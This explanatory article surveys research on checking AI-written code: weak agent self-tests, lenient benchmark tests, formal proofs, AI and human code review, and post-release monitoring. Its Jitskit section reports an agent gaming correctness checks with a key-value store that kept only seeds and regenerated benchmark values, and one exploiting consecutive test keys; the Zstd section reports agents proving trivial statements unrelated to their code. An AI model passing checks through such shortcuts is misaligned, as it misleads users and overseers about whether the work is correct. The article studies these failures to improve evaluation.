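The agents' own tests often used inputs that could not reveal the likely mistakes. Zstd reads some data in the reverse of the order it was written, and agents often forgot to reverse it. Some tested this with data that was the same in both directions, so the faulty program passed. Another feature splits data into four streams, and agents that tested it with four identical streams could not have noticed if the program mixed them up. Agents told to use test-driven development wrote about twice as many tests, but more of them were of this easy kind.

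One common error shows how much depends on the input. A step in the format requires the first of these calculations, and many agents wrote the second:

```
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00
```

The second version combines the bits of the two numbers instead of adding them. If `byte2` is 0, both versions give the same result for every value of `byte1`, so a test with small numbers passes. If `byte1` is 0 and `byte2` is 1, the correct result is 32,768, but the faulty version gives 32,512. Some agents used a solver to prove properties related to this calculation and then wrote the faulty version anyway.

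The exact ranking of the instructions means little. With 80 runs and a success rate of 77%, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, so two conditions need to differ by about 13 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. One condition added only the words "Make no mistakes" and scored slightly higher than the plain prompt, although Luu could find no difference in how the agents worked. Agents using Luu's own skill scored highest. Its instructions included listing likely mistakes, choosing inputs on which competing interpretations give different results, and working out answers again independently. The agents almost never did the last of these, so it is unclear which part helped, if any did.

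Because they come from one task and one model, these results show only that naming a technique did not get this model to use it well, not whether the techniques are effective. Luu's later post, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that more than 99% of the newer model's medium-effort runs on Zstd passed every hidden test, at about $1 each. Astra's random tests used well-structured inputs and found significant bugs, but the success rate was already too high to reveal any benefit.

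Luu therefore gave Astra a harder task, writing a version of the document converter Pandoc. Many of the named techniques now did better than the plain prompt, but with only 25 runs per condition, the plain prompt may have scored low by chance. Test-driven development did poorly again, as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol on both Zstd and IMAP, an email standard. On Pandoc, programs written this way also seemed to do worse on the hidden tests than their visible test results would predict. That suggests a wider evaluation gap, although another condition that produced many small tests did not show the same pattern.

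### Tests that accept wrong programs

The hidden tests used in these experiments can also be too weak. In 2023, EvalPlus showed that HumanEval's tests overstated how many programs were correct, and added many more tests. The expanded version has about 203 tests per problem for the 24 problems that Haeri and Ghelichi used, compared with an average of 7.7 in the original benchmark.

Benchmarks of larger tasks have the same problem. Krentsel and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the changes that the benchmark counted as correct failed tests written by the projects' own developers. At that rate, an agent with a score of 70% would have solved at most about 65% of the tasks. Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified leaves out some tasks from the original SWE-bench because their tests rejected valid repairs.

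#### The store that did not store anything

Weak tests do more harm when an agent keeps revising a program to improve its score, because it has many chances to find something the tests miss. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with a key-value store, which saves a value under a key and returns it on request. In their system, Jitskit, agents repeatedly redesign such a store to make it faster for a particular workload. The main correctness check was that reading a key returns the value most recently written to it.

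After about twelve rounds without progress, the agent's program ran about six times faster and passed every correctness check. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The test values came from YCSB, a standard benchmark that calculates each value from its key and a small seed. The program saved only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read. It returned the right bytes in the tests, but it could not have stored data written by real customers.

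The expected answers were correct in this case, but the inputs were the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend test values with hidden randomness, so that a program cannot reconstruct them, and tests that restart the store or put it under memory pressure.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to both a requirement gap, because nobody had written that the store must keep arbitrary values, and a model gap, because the benchmark's values were predictable. The model gap is clear, but the requirement gap is more debatable, since the rule that a read returns the last value written already excludes the shortcut once arbitrary values are allowed.

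In another of Jitskit's shortcuts, an agent found that the keys in one test were consecutive whole numbers and used them directly as positions, instead of using a hash function to decide where to put each key, as a store normally does. With most real keys, different entries would have landed in the same place and the store would have returned wrong results. Liu and colleagues point out that this would be a legitimate optimisation if the keys in actual use were always consecutive whole numbers, in which case the specification should state it. Whether such a shortcut is a cheat therefore depends on the specification's assumptions about the environment.

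Jitskit now includes a separate auditing agent that periodically inspects the code for such shortcuts and adds tests to block them. With the auditor, its stores were faster than the best existing system in all 18 configurations tried, by up to 4.6 times. The auditor can add tests only for shortcuts it detects, so there is still reason to suspect a large, unexplained gain.

### Turning project rules into checks

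Tests of behaviour don't cover the rules that many projects impose on how agents work, such as which commands to use or where to put new files. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that turns the rules in an `AGENTS.md` file into programs that check them automatically. It handles different rules in different ways:

| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never use `npm run compile` | It intercepts the command before it runs |
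| Code style | Use `async`/`await` instead of `then` | It searches the parsed code for the pattern |
| Structure | Only certain folders may contain new files | It checks file locations and which files import which |
| Design principles | Don't use another component's storage | A language model judges the change and issues a warning |

When a check fails, the agent receives the rule and the place where it broke it, and can correct the problem before it finishes.

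Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The projects had no `AGENTS.md` files at the time of those tasks, so a language model wrote them from the projects' existing guidelines and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks from these files. With its feedback, 88.3% of the final changes broke none of the rules it checks, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had the file to read. The share of tasks solved also rose, from 53.0% to 57.3%.

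The compliance figures favour ContextCov because they come from its own checks, and an agent that revises its work until those checks pass will do well on them. People inspected 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and judged 82.8% to be real, but that figure does not measure how many violations the checks missed. A separate language model reviewed the final changes and found 30.1% free of violations with ContextCov and 29.2% without it, practically no difference. Sharma suggests that this model was flagging other kinds of problems.

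The paper also reports a compliance rate of 50.3% for agents that received feedback from a reviewing model instead, but that number is doubtful. The same table gives those agents 151 clean changes and 1.01 violations per change under both ContextCov's checks and the reviewing model's judgment. Two such different measures are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of figures was probably copied from the other.

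Each check is also an interpretation of a written rule, and the interpretation can be wrong. ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm" (pnpm is a package installer), it would block three competing installers throughout the project, even if the writer meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma considers such false alarms useful because they prompt developers to make the rule more precise. Developers can read and edit the checks before using them, which is easier than predicting how an agent will interpret a sentence.

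### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every input instead of a sample. For the correct bill-splitting program, let b be the total divided by n, rounded down, and r the remainder, so that the total is n × b + r. The program charges b + 1 cents to r of the diners and b cents to the other n − r. The shares add up to

r × (b + 1) + (n − r) × b = n × b + r

which is the total. This holds for every bill and every number of diners, which no finite set of tests could establish. In a system such as Lean or Verus, people write the statement and the proof in a formal language and a program checks each step. It makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, because an invalid step fails the check either way.

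Such a proof closes the evaluation gap as long as the proof checker is sound. Engineers have produced proofs like this for real systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, but Krentsel and colleagues still consider generating correct code for large and complex specifications an open research problem.

The checker cannot determine whether the statement proved is the one somebody needed, and agents sometimes prove trivial statements. In the Zstd experiment, some runs used Verus, which can prove that Rust code matches a specification. Luu found that the agents never applied it to their actual code. They proved facts about simplified versions, often that some position stays within bounds, which was rarely where the bugs were. One proof assumed that three numbers were positive and no larger than a limit, then concluded the same thing. At medium effort, the Verus runs had the lowest success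 rate. Runs with the theorem prover ACL2 did better than those with the plain prompt, but Luu excluded runs in which ACL2 ran out of memory and doubts that it caused the improvement.

Translating an informal claim into a formal one can also weaken it unnoticed. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes a comparison between a proof by OpenAI about the equations of fluid motion and its version in Lean. In one place, the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it established a weaker result than the written proof. The researchers who compared them concluded only that the Lean code had not verified the proof as written, not that the proof was wrong. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one to find such a difference.

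Proofs also depend on assumptions about the environment. A proof that a database survives a power cut may assume that the disk has saved the data when it reports that it has, but some disks report this too early.

Requiring a proof would have ruled out the key-value store that kept only seeds, but it could have missed other faults. Suppose the specification requires that a read return the last value written, for every possible value. No proof could establish this for the seed-only store, because there are far more possible 100-byte values than 16-byte seeds. A store that kept every value in memory could be proved to meet the requirement. But if the specification didn't say that values must survive a restart, that store could lose them all when the machine went down.

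## What review catches and misses

Tests and proofs check only what somebody has written into them. A reviewer, whether a person or a language model, can also notice problems that nobody thought to check for, such as a database that loses its data when it restarts. How much a reviewer notices depends on what they can compare the code with.

### A service charge

Suppose a restaurant records this requirement: "Parties of six or more pay a service charge of 10.00, and the shares must add up to the total." An agent writes this code, which works in cents:

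```
def split_bill(total, n):
    if n < 1:
        raise ValueError("no diners")
    if n > 6:
        total += 1000
    base, extra = divmod(total, n)
    return [base + (1 if i < extra else 0) for i in range(n)]
```

A reviewer who sees only the code can look for internal faults, such as crashes and contradictions, but this code has none. If the check for `n < 1` were missing, a careful reader could notice that the program divides by zero when there are no diners. A charge for parties of more than six, however, looks as reasonable as any other rule.

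A reviewer who has the requirement as well as the code can see that `n > 6` should be `n >= 6`. Six diners with a bill of 110.00 should pay 120.00, including a 10.00 charge, but the program splits only 110.00. If the agent had left the charge out altogether, there would be no incorrect line for the reviewer to notice. To find missing behaviour, a reviewer has to look for each requirement in the code.

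The corrected code conforms to the specification but may still be wrong. If the restaurant waives the charge at lunch and nobody wrote that down, a party of eight at noon pays 10.00 too much. Only someone who knows how the restaurant works would notice the error.

An article published by O'Reilly describes a real case of this kind. Its author had Claude Code build an app that showed when to leave home for the bus. The timing was perfect, but the code contained the ID of the wrong stop, so the bus that arrived was going in the opposite direction. A reviewer could not have known from the code which way the author wanted to go.

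### Where "about half" comes from

The same article claims that analysing code can find only around half of the defects, and that most AI review tools are subject to this limit because they don't know what the code is for. It cites three sources:

- In evaluations called SATE, by the US standards agency NIST, the best static analysis tools detected 50% to 60% of security vulnerabilities. These tools search code for suspicious patterns without running it.
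- Gary McGraw's 2006 book *Software Security* divides security defects about equally into implementation bugs and design flaws.
- In 2024, Charoenwet and colleagues ran five static analysis tools on 815 code changes that had contributed to vulnerabilities. The tools gave no warning for 22% of the changes, and 76% of their warnings in vulnerable functions had nothing to do with the vulnerability.

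None of the three measured an AI reviewer, and all of them concern security. McGraw's figure counts kinds of defect, not the share of defects found. The 2024 result does not support a figure of one half either, since the tools flagged something in most of the changes, though often the wrong thing. A language model can also read names, comments and documentation, which often reveal a program's purpose, so a limit on pattern-matching tools doesn't necessarily apply to it.

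The reasoning behind the claim is sounder than the number. If a web service lets any logged-in user delete anyone's data, and no document says that only administrators may do so, the code may look flawless. A model might still guess that rule because it is common, but it would have no reason to guess that a restaurant waives its charge at lunch.

The article's remedy is to work out the requirements before reviewing the code. A model reads each source file and lists the behaviour it observes, then derives requirements from that list and the project's documentation. It then checks that each item on the list is covered by a requirement and returns to the files where there are gaps. Keeping the list in a file prevents items from being dropped unnoticed when the model loses track of them.

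The author built a tool that does this, the Quality Playbook, and used it on Gson, Google's Java library for the JSON data format. The tool used old complaints on the project's issue tracker to derive requirements for handling empty values. It then found that Gson silently accepted a repeated key if the first value was null. Google's developers merged the fix.

This is a good example, but the requirements came from users' complaints, not from the code. A model that lists the behaviour of `split_bill` would record that parties of more than six pay the charge, and the error would become a requirement. The test writer in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment made the same mistake, treating faulty behaviour as intended once it had seen the code. The method therefore needs sources outside the code, and the article suggests support tickets, design discussions and old chats with the model. It gives no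 detection or false-alarm rates, and its author has applied for a patent on parts of the method.

### Measured rates for AI reviewers

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, measured how many known bugs AI reviewers find. They took bugs from SWE-bench Verified, traced the repaired lines back to the pull request (a proposed change to a project) that had last altered them, and had agents review that earlier change. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of the 174 bugs. The projects had accepted all of these changes, so whatever review took place at the time had missed the bugs. Bugs in a typical batch of new code would probably be easier to find.

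Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although language models acting as judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that picks a reviewer by the quality of its comments could therefore choose one that misses most bugs. The stronger systems did better on serious bugs than on less serious ones. GPT-5.2 found 46% of high-severity bugs and 27% of medium-severity ones.

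*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested newer models. Each model reviewed 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a Python web framework, in response to reported issues. All 90 passed the benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers had the issue's text as a statement of what the code should do, had access to the whole codebase, and could run their own tests. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

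| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

If a sixth of incoming changes are wrong, as the stricter tests imply for Django, 83% are correct without any review, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to check every change, so this modest result does not obviously benefit the company.

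The high acceptance rates may be partly due to the labels. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, a model that compared the issue with the failing test judged that the issue did not require the tested behaviour. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong changes, or 35%. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer described the tested defect in its comments. Approving the change would still be reasonable if the issue did not rule the behaviour out. Either way, anyone using such a reviewer should read its comments on approved changes too.

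Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite tendency. They gave models a written requirement and a short program, which was either correct or contained a known bug, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The models could not run anything. One prompt asked only for a verdict, while another also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code. These are the results on HumanEval:

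| Model | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |

Asking for a fix seems to have encouraged the models to find something to fix. In nearly half of the wrong rejections, the model claimed a logic error that did not exist, and in 14% it invented a requirement. These false alarms add up because most code is correct. If 100 programs in a batch of 1,000 were faulty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the longer prompt would reject about 99 of them, along with 324 of the 900 correct programs.

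Differences between the two experiments probably explain the contrast. The faulty changes to Django had already passed one set of tests, and the prompt told reviewers to reject only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Jin and Chen tested mostly older models on bugs in short functions. A detection rate for AI review is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of bug and the wording of the prompt.

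### Why a second model can make the same mistake

Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding reviewing agents cannot remove the risk of accepting a bad program if they all work from the same incomplete documents. A model that compares the original bill-splitting program with its two lines of pseudocode would approve the program. A more capable reviewer might wonder about the missing cent, but could not tell from the documents whether the diners care about it.

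Models also agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. When a request can be read two ways, a model reviewing the code may therefore favour the same reading as the model that wrote it.

A reviewer's memory of its training data can have a similar effect. Shen and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write the official repairs from the issue text alone, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced every line the text did not already contain. When reviewing at high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong changes for issues whose repair it fully remembered and 31% of those for the other issues. They suggest it may approve a change because it resembles the remembered repair, although those issues may simply be harder to review.

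Giving the reviewer information the writer did not use, such as example results that the user has approved, should help. A different model that sees only the same two lines of pseudocode has no more information about what the user wanted.

### Experiments with human reviewers

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave faulty AI code to students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students described small programs to GPT-4o-mini, and the study's software ran the resulting code on hidden tests. The software gave students the code unchanged if it failed, but if it passed, the software first had the model insert a small bug, such as `count += 2` in place of `count++`. The study covers 917 students and 2,636 attempts at five tasks.

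| | Bug inserted on purpose | Bug that arose from the student's request |
|---|---|---|
| Students who edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 4 | 24 |
| First response solved the problem | 89.9% | 51.2% |

These rates measure how often students repaired the bugs, not how often they would have noticed them unaided. The instructors had warned the students to expect mistakes, and the software displayed the failing tests, so everybody knew the code was wrong.

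The difference between the columns is still informative. The software inserted a bug only after the student's request had produced a correct program, so the only fault was a small slip in the code. In the other cases the request itself was often wrong. One student asked the model to reverse part of an array when the task was to sort it, and even careful reading would have found no fault in the reversal. Pădurean and colleagues caution that the two situations differ too much to compare their difficulty fairly.

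*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. In its experiment, 86 Python programmers judged assertions that a language model had written about a piece of code. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. This weakens the case for having users approve a formal statement of the behaviour they want, since there is a good chance they would approve a wrong one.

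Many reviewers also don't check code against its specification. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Labels marked some passages as AI-generated and displayed the prompt, although people had written all the code. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for the most complex one, but their eyes moved in jumps of the same length, so they did not scan the code in finer detail. Fourteen used the prompt, and only seven of those treated it as a requirement to check the code against. The experiment did not measure how many bugs they found.

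In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested whether an AI review helps a human reviewer. They had 29 developers review programs containing planted problems, with and without comments from GPT-4. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly looked at the code it commented on. With its comments, they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They saved no time, even when given a review that listed every planted problem, because they had to check each comment against the code.

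### What maintainers would merge

People who maintain a project know requirements that don't appear in bug reports. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews.

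The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the models' scores were 24 points lower when maintainers judged the code than when automated tests did.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught those. Others were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The requests seldom stated those conventions, so ignoring them reflects missing requirements as much as faulty code. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of changes rejected may have changed considerably since.

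### How much review takes place

Reviewers can't catch problems in code they don't read. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests on GitHub and found that most AI-generated ones received no review, and that the reviews that did take place came mostly from other AI agents.

Organisations that develop AI do more review, but their reviews also seem to be getting less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 such organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. This decline is only suggestive,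 because cleaner code or longer changes could also explain it.

Opinion surveys record what people believe about their reviewing, which may differ from what they do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of 239 practitioners reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests, but described much the same checks for them as for human-written ones. Participants in Khojah and colleagues' study said they reviewed AI code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they spent more time on it. A Coleman Parkes survey sponsored by Undo, which sells debugging tools, concluded that coding agents have moved the bottleneck to debugging and understanding code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

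Developers' preferences also don't reliably show which kind of review detects more problems. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two AI review tools and generally preferred the one that presented its review at the start. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers also received the AI review at the start, and they stopped looking elsewhere in the code.

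### Evidence from use

Some mistakes appear only after release. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs to the changes that caused them. In every period, a smaller share of merged pull requests from agents than from people had introduced such bugs, though the difference was statistically significant in only one period. Agents may have had easier tasks, so this does not show that their code is safer, but it does not support the fear that merged agent code is much worse.

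Krentsel and colleagues propose making such evidence part of development. The requirements, the evaluator and the assumptions about the environment normally stay fixed while an agent revises the program. Their proposal adds an outer loop that treats the released program as possibly faulty. People and agents watch for misbehaviour, limit the damage, collect evidence and decide which of the three fixed parts was wrong. They then correct that part, and the agent revises the program again.

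| What happens after release | What needs revising |
|---|---|
| A party of eight refuses to pay the charge at lunch | The requirements |
| A branch in Tokyo receives shares with fractions of a yen | The assumptions about the environment |
| A party of six pays no charge although the specification requires one | The evaluator, which lacked a test for exactly six |

In each case, correcting only the program would leave the cause in place, so the next rebuild could bring the fault back. The first case also needs someone with the authority to decide whether the restaurant waives the charge or the customers are wrong. Krentsel and colleagues describe a refund agent whose owners may not realise that large refunds need human approval until it pays out a four-figure sum.

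Staged release, in which a few users receive the new version first, limits the harm from finding faults this way. Suppose a fault affects one bill in 1,000 and the program handles 100,000 bills a day. A full release would produce about 100 wrong bills on the first day. A release to 1% of users would produce one on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. However, the smaller release may take several days to reveal the fault, and rare events such as a public holiday may not occur during that time.

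Someone also has to notice when a bill is wrong. Automatic monitoring can check that the shares add up on every real bill, but it only applies rules that people have already thought of. Customers can reject a result for reasons nobody wrote down, though many will pay an unjustified charge without complaint. The outer loop is still a proposal, based on long practice in safety and security engineering. Krentsel and colleagues argue for it but don't report a trial.

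The practices below are listed roughly in order of how much human time each takes per change, from least to most. The order is an estimate, because few studies have measured that time.

| Practice | Failure it can detect | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of the code alone | Internal faults | Reading comments and dismissing false alarms |
| AI review against the specification | Missing or altered behaviour | The same, plus writing the specification |
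| Staged release with monitoring | Broken rules under real conditions | Setting up the checks and investigating alarms |
| Human review against the specification | Missing or altered behaviour, and poor code quality | An average of 48 minutes per review in the small experiment that InfoQ described |
| Investigating users' complaints | Unwritten requirements and wrong assumptions, after some harm | Tracing each complaint to its cause and settling what the program should do |
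| Review by someone who knows the intent | Unwritten requirements, before release | The time of the few people who know what the software is for |

It makes sense to use the less demanding practices on every change and save the last for decisions where a mistake would cause serious problems. The person who knows the intent can check the results without reading the code. The restaurant's manager could look at a dozen sample bills, including one from a lunch for eight, and spot the unwanted charge in a minute or two.
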